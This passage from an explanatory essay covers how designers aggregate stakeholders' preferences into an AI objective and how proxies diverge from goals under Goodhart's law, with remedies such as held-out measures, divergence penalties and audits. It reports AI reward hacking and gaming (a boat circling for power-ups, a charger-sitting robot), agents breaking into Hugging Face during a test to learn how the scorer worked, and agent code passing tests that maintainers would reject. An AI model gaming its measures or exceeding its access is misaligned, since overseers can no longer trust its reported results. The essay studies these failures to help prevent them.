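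The people who eat the food did not take part. *WeBuildAI* explains that they rarely know where the food comes from, and that the charity did not have their contact details, for privacy reasons. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. That is a reasonable substitute on questions of logistics, but a pantry manager's interests can differ from those of the people the pantry serves. The other participants, apart from the charity's staff, had answered an email. All but one of the participants were white.

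Leaving people out can also cause a project to fail. Lee and colleagues cite software meant to set fairer school start times in Boston. The city never adopted it because families objected that it ignored things that mattered to them.

### Weights, choices and discussion

The most direct way to find out what people want is to ask them for weights. They can then see the whole rule and correct it, but few passengers know how many minutes of delay a sharp stop is worth. A designer can instead infer the figure from choices between journeys. Suppose a passenger prefers a 20-minute trip with one sharp stop to a 15-minute trip with three. If each stop bothers her as much as b extra minutes, then:

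20 + b < 15 + 3b, so b > 2.5

If she also prefers a 15-minute trip with two stops to a 20-minute trip with one, b must be less than 5. Further choices would narrow the range. The calculation assumes that every stop is equally bad, which may be wrong.

At the charity, participants each chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times, and a program estimated how much weight each person gave to eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Many also wrote their own scoring rules. For the 14 people with results for both methods, the estimated weights predicted an average of 83% of their answers to new questions, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. The test gave the estimated weights an advantage, because the new questions were of the same kind as those the program had learned from. For one volunteer, the estimated weights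 were right only 56% of the time, while her own rules were right 80% of the time.

The method also affected what people said they wanted. When one staff member wrote rules, she favoured recipients in poor areas. When she chose between pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually kept the weights from her choices, which she considered more realistic. The director of a shelter kept his rules, although they predicted his answers less well (76% against 90%), because he thought that a policy should come from principles and not case-by-case decisions.

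In a deliberation, people give reasons and hear other people's before deciding. The charity's participants did a little of this when they looked at one another's weights. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One staff member began to wonder whether she had heard mainly from the volunteers who complained. A form or a set of paired choices could have corrected her mistake only if she had also seen other people's answers. But discussion takes time, and the most confident speakers may sway the rest.

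### A majority that goes in a circle

Once the taxi company knows how each group ranks the policies, it might give each group one vote and compare the policies two at a time.

- Direct beats Main Roads, with the votes of passengers and cyclists.
- Main Roads beats Slow, with the votes of passengers and residents.
- Slow beats Direct, with the votes of residents and cyclists.

Whichever policy the company chooses, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. Each group ranks the policies consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No performance measure can reproduce those preferences, because a measure gives each policy a number, and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle.

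The company could hold two rounds of voting, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy in the second. The order of voting then decides the result. If Direct faces Main Roads first, Slow wins in the end. If Main Roads faces Slow first, Direct wins. If Slow faces Direct first, Main Roads wins. A manager who knows the rankings can get any of the three by choosing which two policies face each other first.

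### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a rule has to turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking. With a finite number of voters, no rule can do this and also meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
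- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group orders X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences the group follows whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting between pairs of options meets the three conditions but can fail to produce a ranking. The Borda rule, which the charity used, always produces a ranking but violates independence. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. In the taxi example, every policy gets 3 points.

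To see how the Borda rule breaks independence, suppose five people rank three food pantries. Three rank A first, then B, then C, and the other two rank B first, then C, then A. B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. If C is closed, A beats B by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. This could happen at the charity, because the algorithm leaves out organisations that are closed when a donation comes in.

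Under Arrow's theorem, some votes can still produce consistent rankings. Suppose the company asks only about top speed, and each person likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting among an odd number of people then always gives a consistent ranking. Designers can avoid some circular rankings by asking about one attribute at a time, if people's preferences on it follow this pattern.

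The theorem also applies only to rules that have too little information about how much people care. The passengers' ranking would be the same whether Slow added a minute or an hour to their trip. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when utilities record how strongly each person prefers each option, if one person's utility can't be compared with another's.

### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

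John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 gives the best-known argument for adding utilities. It assumes that each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and that the group's preferences do too. If the group is indifferent whenever every member is indifferent, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + a₃U₃ + …

If the group also prefers any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

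The taxi company could apply this by giving each group's favourite policy a utility of 1 and its least favourite 0. If passengers are indifferent between Main Roads and a coin toss between Direct and Slow, Main Roads gets 0.5 on their scale. The other groups' middle scores below come from similar comparisons.

| Policy | Passengers | Residents | Cyclists | Equal weights | Passengers count double | Residents count double |
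|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Main Roads | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The circle is gone, but each policy wins under one of the three weightings. The choice of stakeholders matters here too, because Main Roads wins under equal weights if the company leaves out the cyclists.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and neither can data on people's choices, because doubling all the passengers' utilities would leave their predicted choices between gambles unchanged. To set the weights, somebody has to judge whether a passenger's lost minutes matter more or less than a cyclist's extra danger. Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 also involves a judgment, since it treats the gap between best and worst outcomes as equally important for each group. Measuring utilities by what people would pay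 gives more influence to people with more money.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that adding utilities ignores fairness. Suppose two equally needy pantries want the same load of food. With equal weights and equal utilities, the sum is the same whether the charity tosses a coin or gives the load to the pantry it always favours. Many people would prefer the coin toss, which gives both pantries a chance. A group with that preference breaks the independence condition, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to it.

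### How the charity combined its votes

For each donation at 412 Food Rescue, every participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. This avoids asking anyone for utilities, but it still compares the strength of different people's preferences, because one place in a ranking counts as one point for every participant, however much that participant cares about the difference.

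Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they proposed giving 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of the 15 people asked gave staff the most, because staff knew the whole operation. The final algorithm used 23 models, including three from staff and eight from recipient organisations, so each staff member had about 15% of the vote and each recipient organisation's representative had 3%. Staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on other factors, so these shares increase the weight of those two factors in the measure.

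*WeBuildAI* reports a test of the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| Result | Staff's own decisions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is equal shares, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where recipients' clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
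| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm shared the food more evenly and shortened the drives, so the staff's decisions had not been on the Pareto front for these two goals. The researchers attributed the uneven shares to habits such as remembering recent recipients, rather than to a deliberate policy. The result is good for the charity, but it is weak evidence of how well the method settles real conflicts, because both goals improved on average. The test was also a simulation, in which volunteers could not turn down a drive.

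### Checking a measure against people's judgement

The charity's test compared results, but a designer can also check whether a measure ranks behaviour as people do. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, does this for one person and one reward function. The person compares pairs of trajectories, or pairs of gambles between trajectories. The reward function ranks the same pairs by expected return, with whatever discount factor the designer has chosen. Then:

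coefficient = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y counts those that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it ranks above parking. Most people would rather leave the car parked. They would agree with the reward function on the other five of the six pairs that these four options form. Subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements and dividing by the number of pairs gives a coefficient of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

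If the designer raises the crash penalty to 91 points, the risky policy averages −0.1 and the coefficient rises to its maximum of 1. But a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred would still average about 9 points, far more than a parked car. The coefficient reflects this only if somebody includes such a policy in the comparison. It also counts every reversed pair equally, so a mistake about a death lowers it no more than a mistake about a bumpy ride.

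The coefficient has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to write down the true reward function. It also stays the same when designers multiply all rewards by a positive number, or add hints by a standard method that doesn't change which policies are best, as long as the trajectories compared have the same mix of starting states.

The coefficient's inventors tested it on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The participants chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that looks for food and water on a small grid. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and tried to pick the reward function that matched it. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they had only the ranking and the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient.

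The study shows that the number helps engineers use a ranking they already have. It provides less evidence about stakeholders, because the researchers produced the "expert" ranking from the task's true score rather than from a person's judgment. That score counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Real people may be inconsistent or unsure, and the study did not count the time it takes to rank trajectories.

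The researchers leave the case of several experts to future work. A designer could calculate a separate coefficient for each group, and the taxi example shows why an average would mislead. With equal weights, the company ranks Slow first, Main Roads second and Direct last. The coefficient is 0.33 for residents and 0.33 for cyclists, but −1 for passengers, whose ranking is the reverse of the company's. This does not prove the measure wrong, since no ranking could satisfy all three groups, but it lets the company see that the passengers have lost out.

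### Are preferences the wrong thing to collect?

All these methods begin with what people prefer. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix people's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who ranks work above family may be ambitious or may be giving in to an employer, and the ranking is the same either way. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, they seem to differ only in taste, although each side has arguments that the other might accept in part.

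Economists have tried to filter preferences, for example by ignoring choices people make under the influence of addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide which choices to ignore, and that preferences alone can't settle this. They propose "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about together with some structure, such as why the person cares about it or the practice it belongs to.

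One such method is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of the paper, developed with others. In one test, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. To get past slogans, it asked what they would pay attention to in a good answer. Some people who first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser to follow in that situation, and an algorithm used these judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

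That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but people can find a process fair and still be wrong about whether it captured their values. The interviewer must also filter out anything that does not count as a value under the method, which gives the method's designers a good deal of influence. Edelman and colleagues answer that they restrict only the form of a value, as grammar restricts the form of a sentence but not what people say. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

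The objection is strong against measures that infer preferences from clicks, but weaker against the charity's method, in which people spent hours on their answers, explained their thinking aloud and could revise their models. Asking people for reasons can improve a set of preferences without replacing it. A designer who has collected values still needs a way to trade them off when they conflict.

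### Can a benchmark certify alignment?

LaCroix argues that a complex system can be aligned only to some degree and only with particular people, and that a system that suits its owner may harm the owner's neighbours. He expects the difficulty to grow as systems do more kinds of work, in more places, for more varied groups. A single score for alignment with everyone would therefore hide a decision about how much each person's interests count.

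His argument against benchmarks is different and would hold even if there were only one stakeholder. He argues that measuring how far a proxy falls short of the true goal requires a formal statement of that goal, and anyone who had such a statement could use it to build a better proxy. He concludes that for sufficiently complex goals, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle.

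LaCroix's argument goes too far if it means that tests can't detect misalignment. A passenger can tell that one journey was worse than another without having a formula for a good journey, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses only such judgements. A low value for cyclists is evidence that the measure doesn't serve them, but a high value doesn't prove that it does, because the coefficient covers only the cases somebody thought to compare. LaCroix's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a claim that a system has passed a test than to a claim that it has failed one.

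### Who keeps the power?

A process can consult everyone and still leave control with whoever runs it. At the charity, the researchers selected the eight factors from those that had reliable data and that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews. They also chose the Borda rule. Participants mostly liked it, but three had trouble thinking of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that it was the best choice. A dispatcher still makes the final choice from 12 recommendations. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

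Participants supported some of this control. They gave staff the largest share of the votes, and almost all wanted a person to make the final decision, since a dispatcher may know things the algorithm doesn't. Supporters of "fair process" go further and argue that a system can count as aligned if people accept how its goals were chosen, even when they disagree about the goals. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can still produce a poor proxy, and that people with more expertise and information will have more influence over any real procedure.

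Publishing the choices would reduce that advantage. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose that anyone who deploys a learning system should keep a public record of what it optimises and why. A Reward Report has six sections:

- System details: who runs the system, and over what dates the reward function applies.
- Optimisation intent: the goal, the metrics in the reward, and other metrics that the operator monitors but leaves out of it.
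- Institutional interface: whose interests are involved, whose the designers leave out, and how people can contest a decision.
- Implementation: how the designers measured and weighted each part of the reward.
- Evaluation: what tests the system has undergone, and what standards it has to meet.
- Maintenance: when the designers will review the report, what events will force an earlier review, and a log of past changes.

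For the taxi company, such a report would have to state that the measure weights passengers, residents and cyclists equally, and explain why. A cyclist who disagreed could then challenge that specific decision.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August 2022 that was meant to improve from user feedback. The report includes questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, what outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public use. The example shows that designers can fill in such a report, but it doesn't show that doing so changes what a company does.

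A report gives outsiders power only if somebody can enforce it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that, among other events, a demand for an audit from a group with the right to make one should force a review. Waymo refused a request from the Austin school district. If the district had had a binding right to an audit, it could at least have made the company re-examine how its cars weighed the children's safety.

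## How a proxy comes apart from what people want

Even a measure that every stakeholder accepts usually contains proxies, because people can count clicks or arrests but not satisfaction or crime. A proxy may correlate closely with the goal until somebody starts to maximise it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put Goodhart's law in its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

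A proxy can diverge from what people want for several reasons. The measurement may contain errors, or the proxy may leave out something people care about. The agent may also create conditions in which an old correlation no longer holds, or it may game the measure. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

### Selecting on measurement error

Suppose a taxi company tests 1,000 driving policies and wants the best one. It standardises the test scores and the policies' true values, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and so does any weighted sum of them) and have a correlation of ρ, then:

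average value of policies with score s = ρ × s

With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that scores 3 is worth 2.4 on average. The values of policies with that score have a standard deviation of 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)), so only about one in six is worth 3 or more.

A policy can score highly on a test because it is good or because it was lucky, so a company that picks the top scorer selects for both quality and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and argue that it affects every inexact measure.

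The harm is modest, however. The best of 1,000 scores will be about 3.2, and the policy with that score will be worth about 2.6 on average, while a policy chosen at random would be worth 0. The company will be disappointed if it expected 3.2, but it was right to pick the top score.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to overcome, because one can correct for the error. The correction matters most when some policies were tested longer than others. Suppose policy A scores 3 in a short test with an error variance of 1, and policy B scores 2 in a long test with an error variance of 0.25. If true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best estimate of a policy's value is its score divided by one plus the error variance. That gives 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so the company should choose B despite its lower score.

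### When a few errors are huge

These results depend on the bell curve. Suppose instead that the test is exact, except that each policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a glitch that adds 10 points to its score. The correlation between score and value is then 0.95, so this test looks better than the previous one. The table shows what happens as the company raises the passing score.

| Score needed | Share of passing policies with the glitch | Average value of passing policies |
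|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

A moderately demanding company gets good policies, but a very demanding one gets policies no better than random, because glitches are far more common than policies really worth 5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of selecting options by a proxy score can depend on how likely extreme errors are. Suppose each score is the option's true value plus an independent error, and only options that score above a threshold are kept. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the kept options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. (The proof needs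 a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails.) If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average for the kept options grows without limit instead.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that score and value can become negatively correlated among the top scorers when errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors relatively common. The paper warns that selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and value, can be counterproductive. This limit is about half of the options at a correlation of 0.9, and it falls to 1% only at a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is very cautious for some kinds of error. In the glitch example, a company following it would stop at about the top third, but the average value keeps rising until the company selects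 only about the top 1%.

Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed errors are safe only if they are independent of value. Suppose the test is exact except for policies worth between −1 and 1, where its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then nearly always go to mediocre policies with large positive errors. The policies that pass are worth less than 1 on average, however high the company sets the threshold.

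### Leaving out an attribute

More accurate tests don't help if the proxy leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of all four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

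Suppose revenue and quality each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. The agent then shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

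The agent does good at first, because revenue and quality are scarce and diversity and well-being are plentiful. A team that checked the results early would conclude that the proxy worked. After the midpoint the agent does harm, and it leaves people worse off than when it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can happen with any fixed proxy that omits an attribute. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are one way to meet the last condition. Under these assumptions, an agent that fully maximises the proxy will push true value below any given level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot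 fall below zero.

The theorem applies to an agent that never stops optimising. A weaker agent might never get past the midpoint, and people would then be better off with it than with no agent, even though its proxy is flawed. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent has no way to trade the omitted attribute for a higher score. A robot vacuum can't spend its owner's savings to get a cleaner floor, so its designer can safely leave savings out of the measure.

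### When an old correlation fails

A proxy may be accurate in ordinary conditions and fail in the conditions that the agent creates. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and compare it to wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limits. Damage predictions based on such a gauge would be good for most storms but too low for the worst ones.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an example in simulated traffic, where a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when the self-driving cars drive much as people do. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under ordinary driving.

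In a made-up example, ten cars share a road at 40 km/h. One of them stops at the end of a slip road and blocks the car behind it, which leaves room for the other eight to drive at 60 km/h. The average speed rises to 48 km/h, even though two of the cars are stopped.

A correlation can also fail because the proxy never caused the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If training rewards length, the model will produce longer answers that contain no more information.

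In other cases the proxy helps bring about the goal but has no value by itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for cleaning the house, which then takes 100 steps to get dirty again. The robot has to charge its battery before it can clean, so the designer adds 5 points for each step on the charger. Over the long run, cleaning earns about 1 point per step and sitting on the charger earns 5, so the robot gets the highest score by staying on the charger and never cleaning.

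### Gaming by the agent

The vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again is gaming its measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists other cases, including a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. People game measures too, as when some universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings. Campbell's law, which is also related to Goodhart's, holds that the more a number is used to make social decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

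Gaming is harder to deal with than ordinary error. A faulty wind gauge is always wrong in the same way, so its users can learn to allow for the error. But if designers fix one loophole in a measure, an agent that is still maximising its score will look for another.

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said its models were unlikely to manipulate their reward deliberately because they weren't capable enough, but warned that later models might be capable enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

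### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, because it never reverses the owner's order, although it ties some policies that the owner would rank differently.

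Leaving out details can likewise be safe or unsafe. Suppose the attic is really worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy still scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, but the owner now prefers the kitchen.

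The two safe proxies are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it could clean a room on some days and not others, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom could give a worse robot a higher score. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, averages 1 point on this proxy and 1 for the owner. A robot that cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner.

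Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that give every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't change this. But if the list of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks some policies above others without matching the true reward's ranking exactly.

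A hackable proxy could go wrong, but Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their definition counts a tiny reversal in ranking the same as a disastrous one. It also counts harmless reversals, such as a dishwashing robot's reward ranking washing dishes above solving climate change. They describe experiments in which Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of them.

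Laidlaw and colleagues use a definition closer to what designers worry about. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the agent that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, an imperfect proxy can still be good enough to use.

### How large the gap is in practice

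Some American health systems chose patients for extra care using a score that predicted their costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 18% to about 47%. The disparity arose because costs reflect access to care as well as need, and not because anyone had gamed the measure. When the researchers and the software's developer tried a proxy that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84%. This better proxy required health data that the original model didn't use.

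In a more recent example from software, a 2026 METR study asked maintainers of open-source projects to review changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. If an agent's changes pass the tests 80% of the time and maintainers would reject half of those, only 40% of its changes are acceptable. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Tests can check whether code works, but maintainers also have to be able to read it and maintain it for years.

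Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A manager who judged AI tools by coding activity could see a gain six times as large as one who counted releases would. The extra activity may still have improved existing products or may lead to later releases. Releases are also a proxy. If the goal is software that people use, the download figures suggest that even 30% may overstate the gain.

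### Several measures, and one kept out of training

The simplest remedy is to use more than one measure. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.8 with true value and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a correlation of 0.88. A policy that scores 3 on the standardised average then has an expected true value of about 2.65, compared with 2.4 for a policy that scores 3 on a single test.

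Extra measures help much more when the danger is a rare, huge error. Suppose the taxi company runs its glitchy test twice and ranks policies by the lower of their two scores. If the glitches are independent, both runs inflate the same policy's score only once in a million times. The company pays for twice as much testing, and if the measures cover different goals, it also has to decide how to combine them. Extra measures don't help if they share a fault, as when a platform tracks ten kinds of engagement and none of them reflects regret.

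A team can also keep one measure out of training and use it to check the others. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A good measure kept out of training would have shown the collapse.

One drawback of holding a measure out of training is that the agent can't learn from it. Another is that the measure becomes less reliable the more the team uses it to choose between versions. If the team trains 100 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score, it is selecting partly for errors in that score.

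The team also has to hold out the right measure. In the recommender example, well-being falls from the start, so a team that watched only well-being would stop at once and miss the rise in true value from 16 to 20. Another weakness of old data is that they record only past choices, so a test on them can't detect whether new recommendations change what a user likes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this weakness with a simulation.

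### Staying close to known behaviour

Because many proxies fail only in unfamiliar conditions, designers can limit how far an agent departs from behaviour they already know. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers, and the language model then learns to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(P‖Q)

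KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) is the new model's probability of giving answer x, Q(x) is the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second line defines the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and a fault in the reward model gives that answer a million points. A new model that produces it once in a thousand times gains about 1,000 points on average, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.006. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value isn't heavy-tailed, those policies score no higher on it than the original model.

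Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² ÷ Q(x)

In the same example, this comes to about 1, or roughly 170 times the KL divergence, because it penalises a large increase in the probability of a very rare answer much more heavily. They apply the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as to its actions, since one unusual turn can take a car somewhere it has never been. They prove that training with this penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward over the base policy, and that the penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with true reward.

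In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, penalties based on the situations an agent reached led to better true performance in all four than penalties based on its actions alone. In some settings, it was hard to find an action-based penalty that prevented hacking and still left room for improvement.

It isn't clear how often heavy tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for answers that would fool one of the models. The best answer they found was so unlikely under the original model that giving it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by less than 0.03. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true performance fell after too much training on a reward model. Kwa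 and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and value are not independent, in which case a KL penalty may not be enough even with light tails.

This remedy may make an agent miss a much better way of doing the job, because it keeps the agent close to known behaviour. The penalty also offers little protection if the known behaviour was bad. And the designers have to judge how well the proxy correlates with a true reward that they can't observe.

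### Human audits

People can check a sample of the agent's work, as METR's maintainers did. This can reveal attributes that nobody thought to include in the measure, but it takes skilled people's time. A random sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If one policy in 1,000 has an inflated score, an auditor who examines 300 random policies has only a 26% chance of finding one.

Auditors are much more likely to find a fault if they examine the highest-scoring policies first. In the glitch example, 97% of the policies that score above 4 have the glitch, so examining one of them would probably reveal it. Auditors still need a random sample to estimate how common a fault is. An agent that trains on their approval may also learn to exploit them by looking good to them.

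Verifying AI agents' work has costs beyond the auditors' wages, according to an economic model in Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In the model, agents divide their computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. They also value their firm's profit. When all firms spend more on verification, the agents do more useful work, which raises demand for human labour and therefore wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly cancels the improvement. More verification therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off, although it can if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification at once. These results are theoretical and depend on the assumption that the agents care about profit.

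### Revising the proxy

In the recommender example, the original proxy worked well until the attributes reached 5 each, so the designers could have used it for a while and then replaced it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how to choose the attributes at each revision. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in it divided by the resources that increase takes. When the limit is on the sum of the attributes' squares, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1 ÷ (2s).

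At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to reward revenue and quality. When all four are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and there is nothing left to gain. If the agent continues until revenue and quality reach 6, their sensitivity falls to about 0.08 while that of diversity and well-being rises to about 0.13, so the proxy should reward diversity and well-being instead.

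This works only if the agent makes efficient trade-offs, changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and does not interfere with them. An inefficient agent might destroy much well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without assuming efficiency, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the agent off immediately.

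Another option is to require the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. That prevents the damage but can also prevent any benefit. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the total of revenue and quality can't rise above its starting value of 2.

Combining the two ideas works better. At each revision, the designers reward one of the most sensitive attributes and one of the least sensitive, and hold the rest fixed. In the first round, the agent might trade well-being for revenue until both are at 5, which raises true value from 16 to 18. In the second, it trades diversity for quality until both are also at 5, and true value reaches its maximum of 20. But to set these proxies, the designers have to measure well-being, which they had left out because doing so was so hard.

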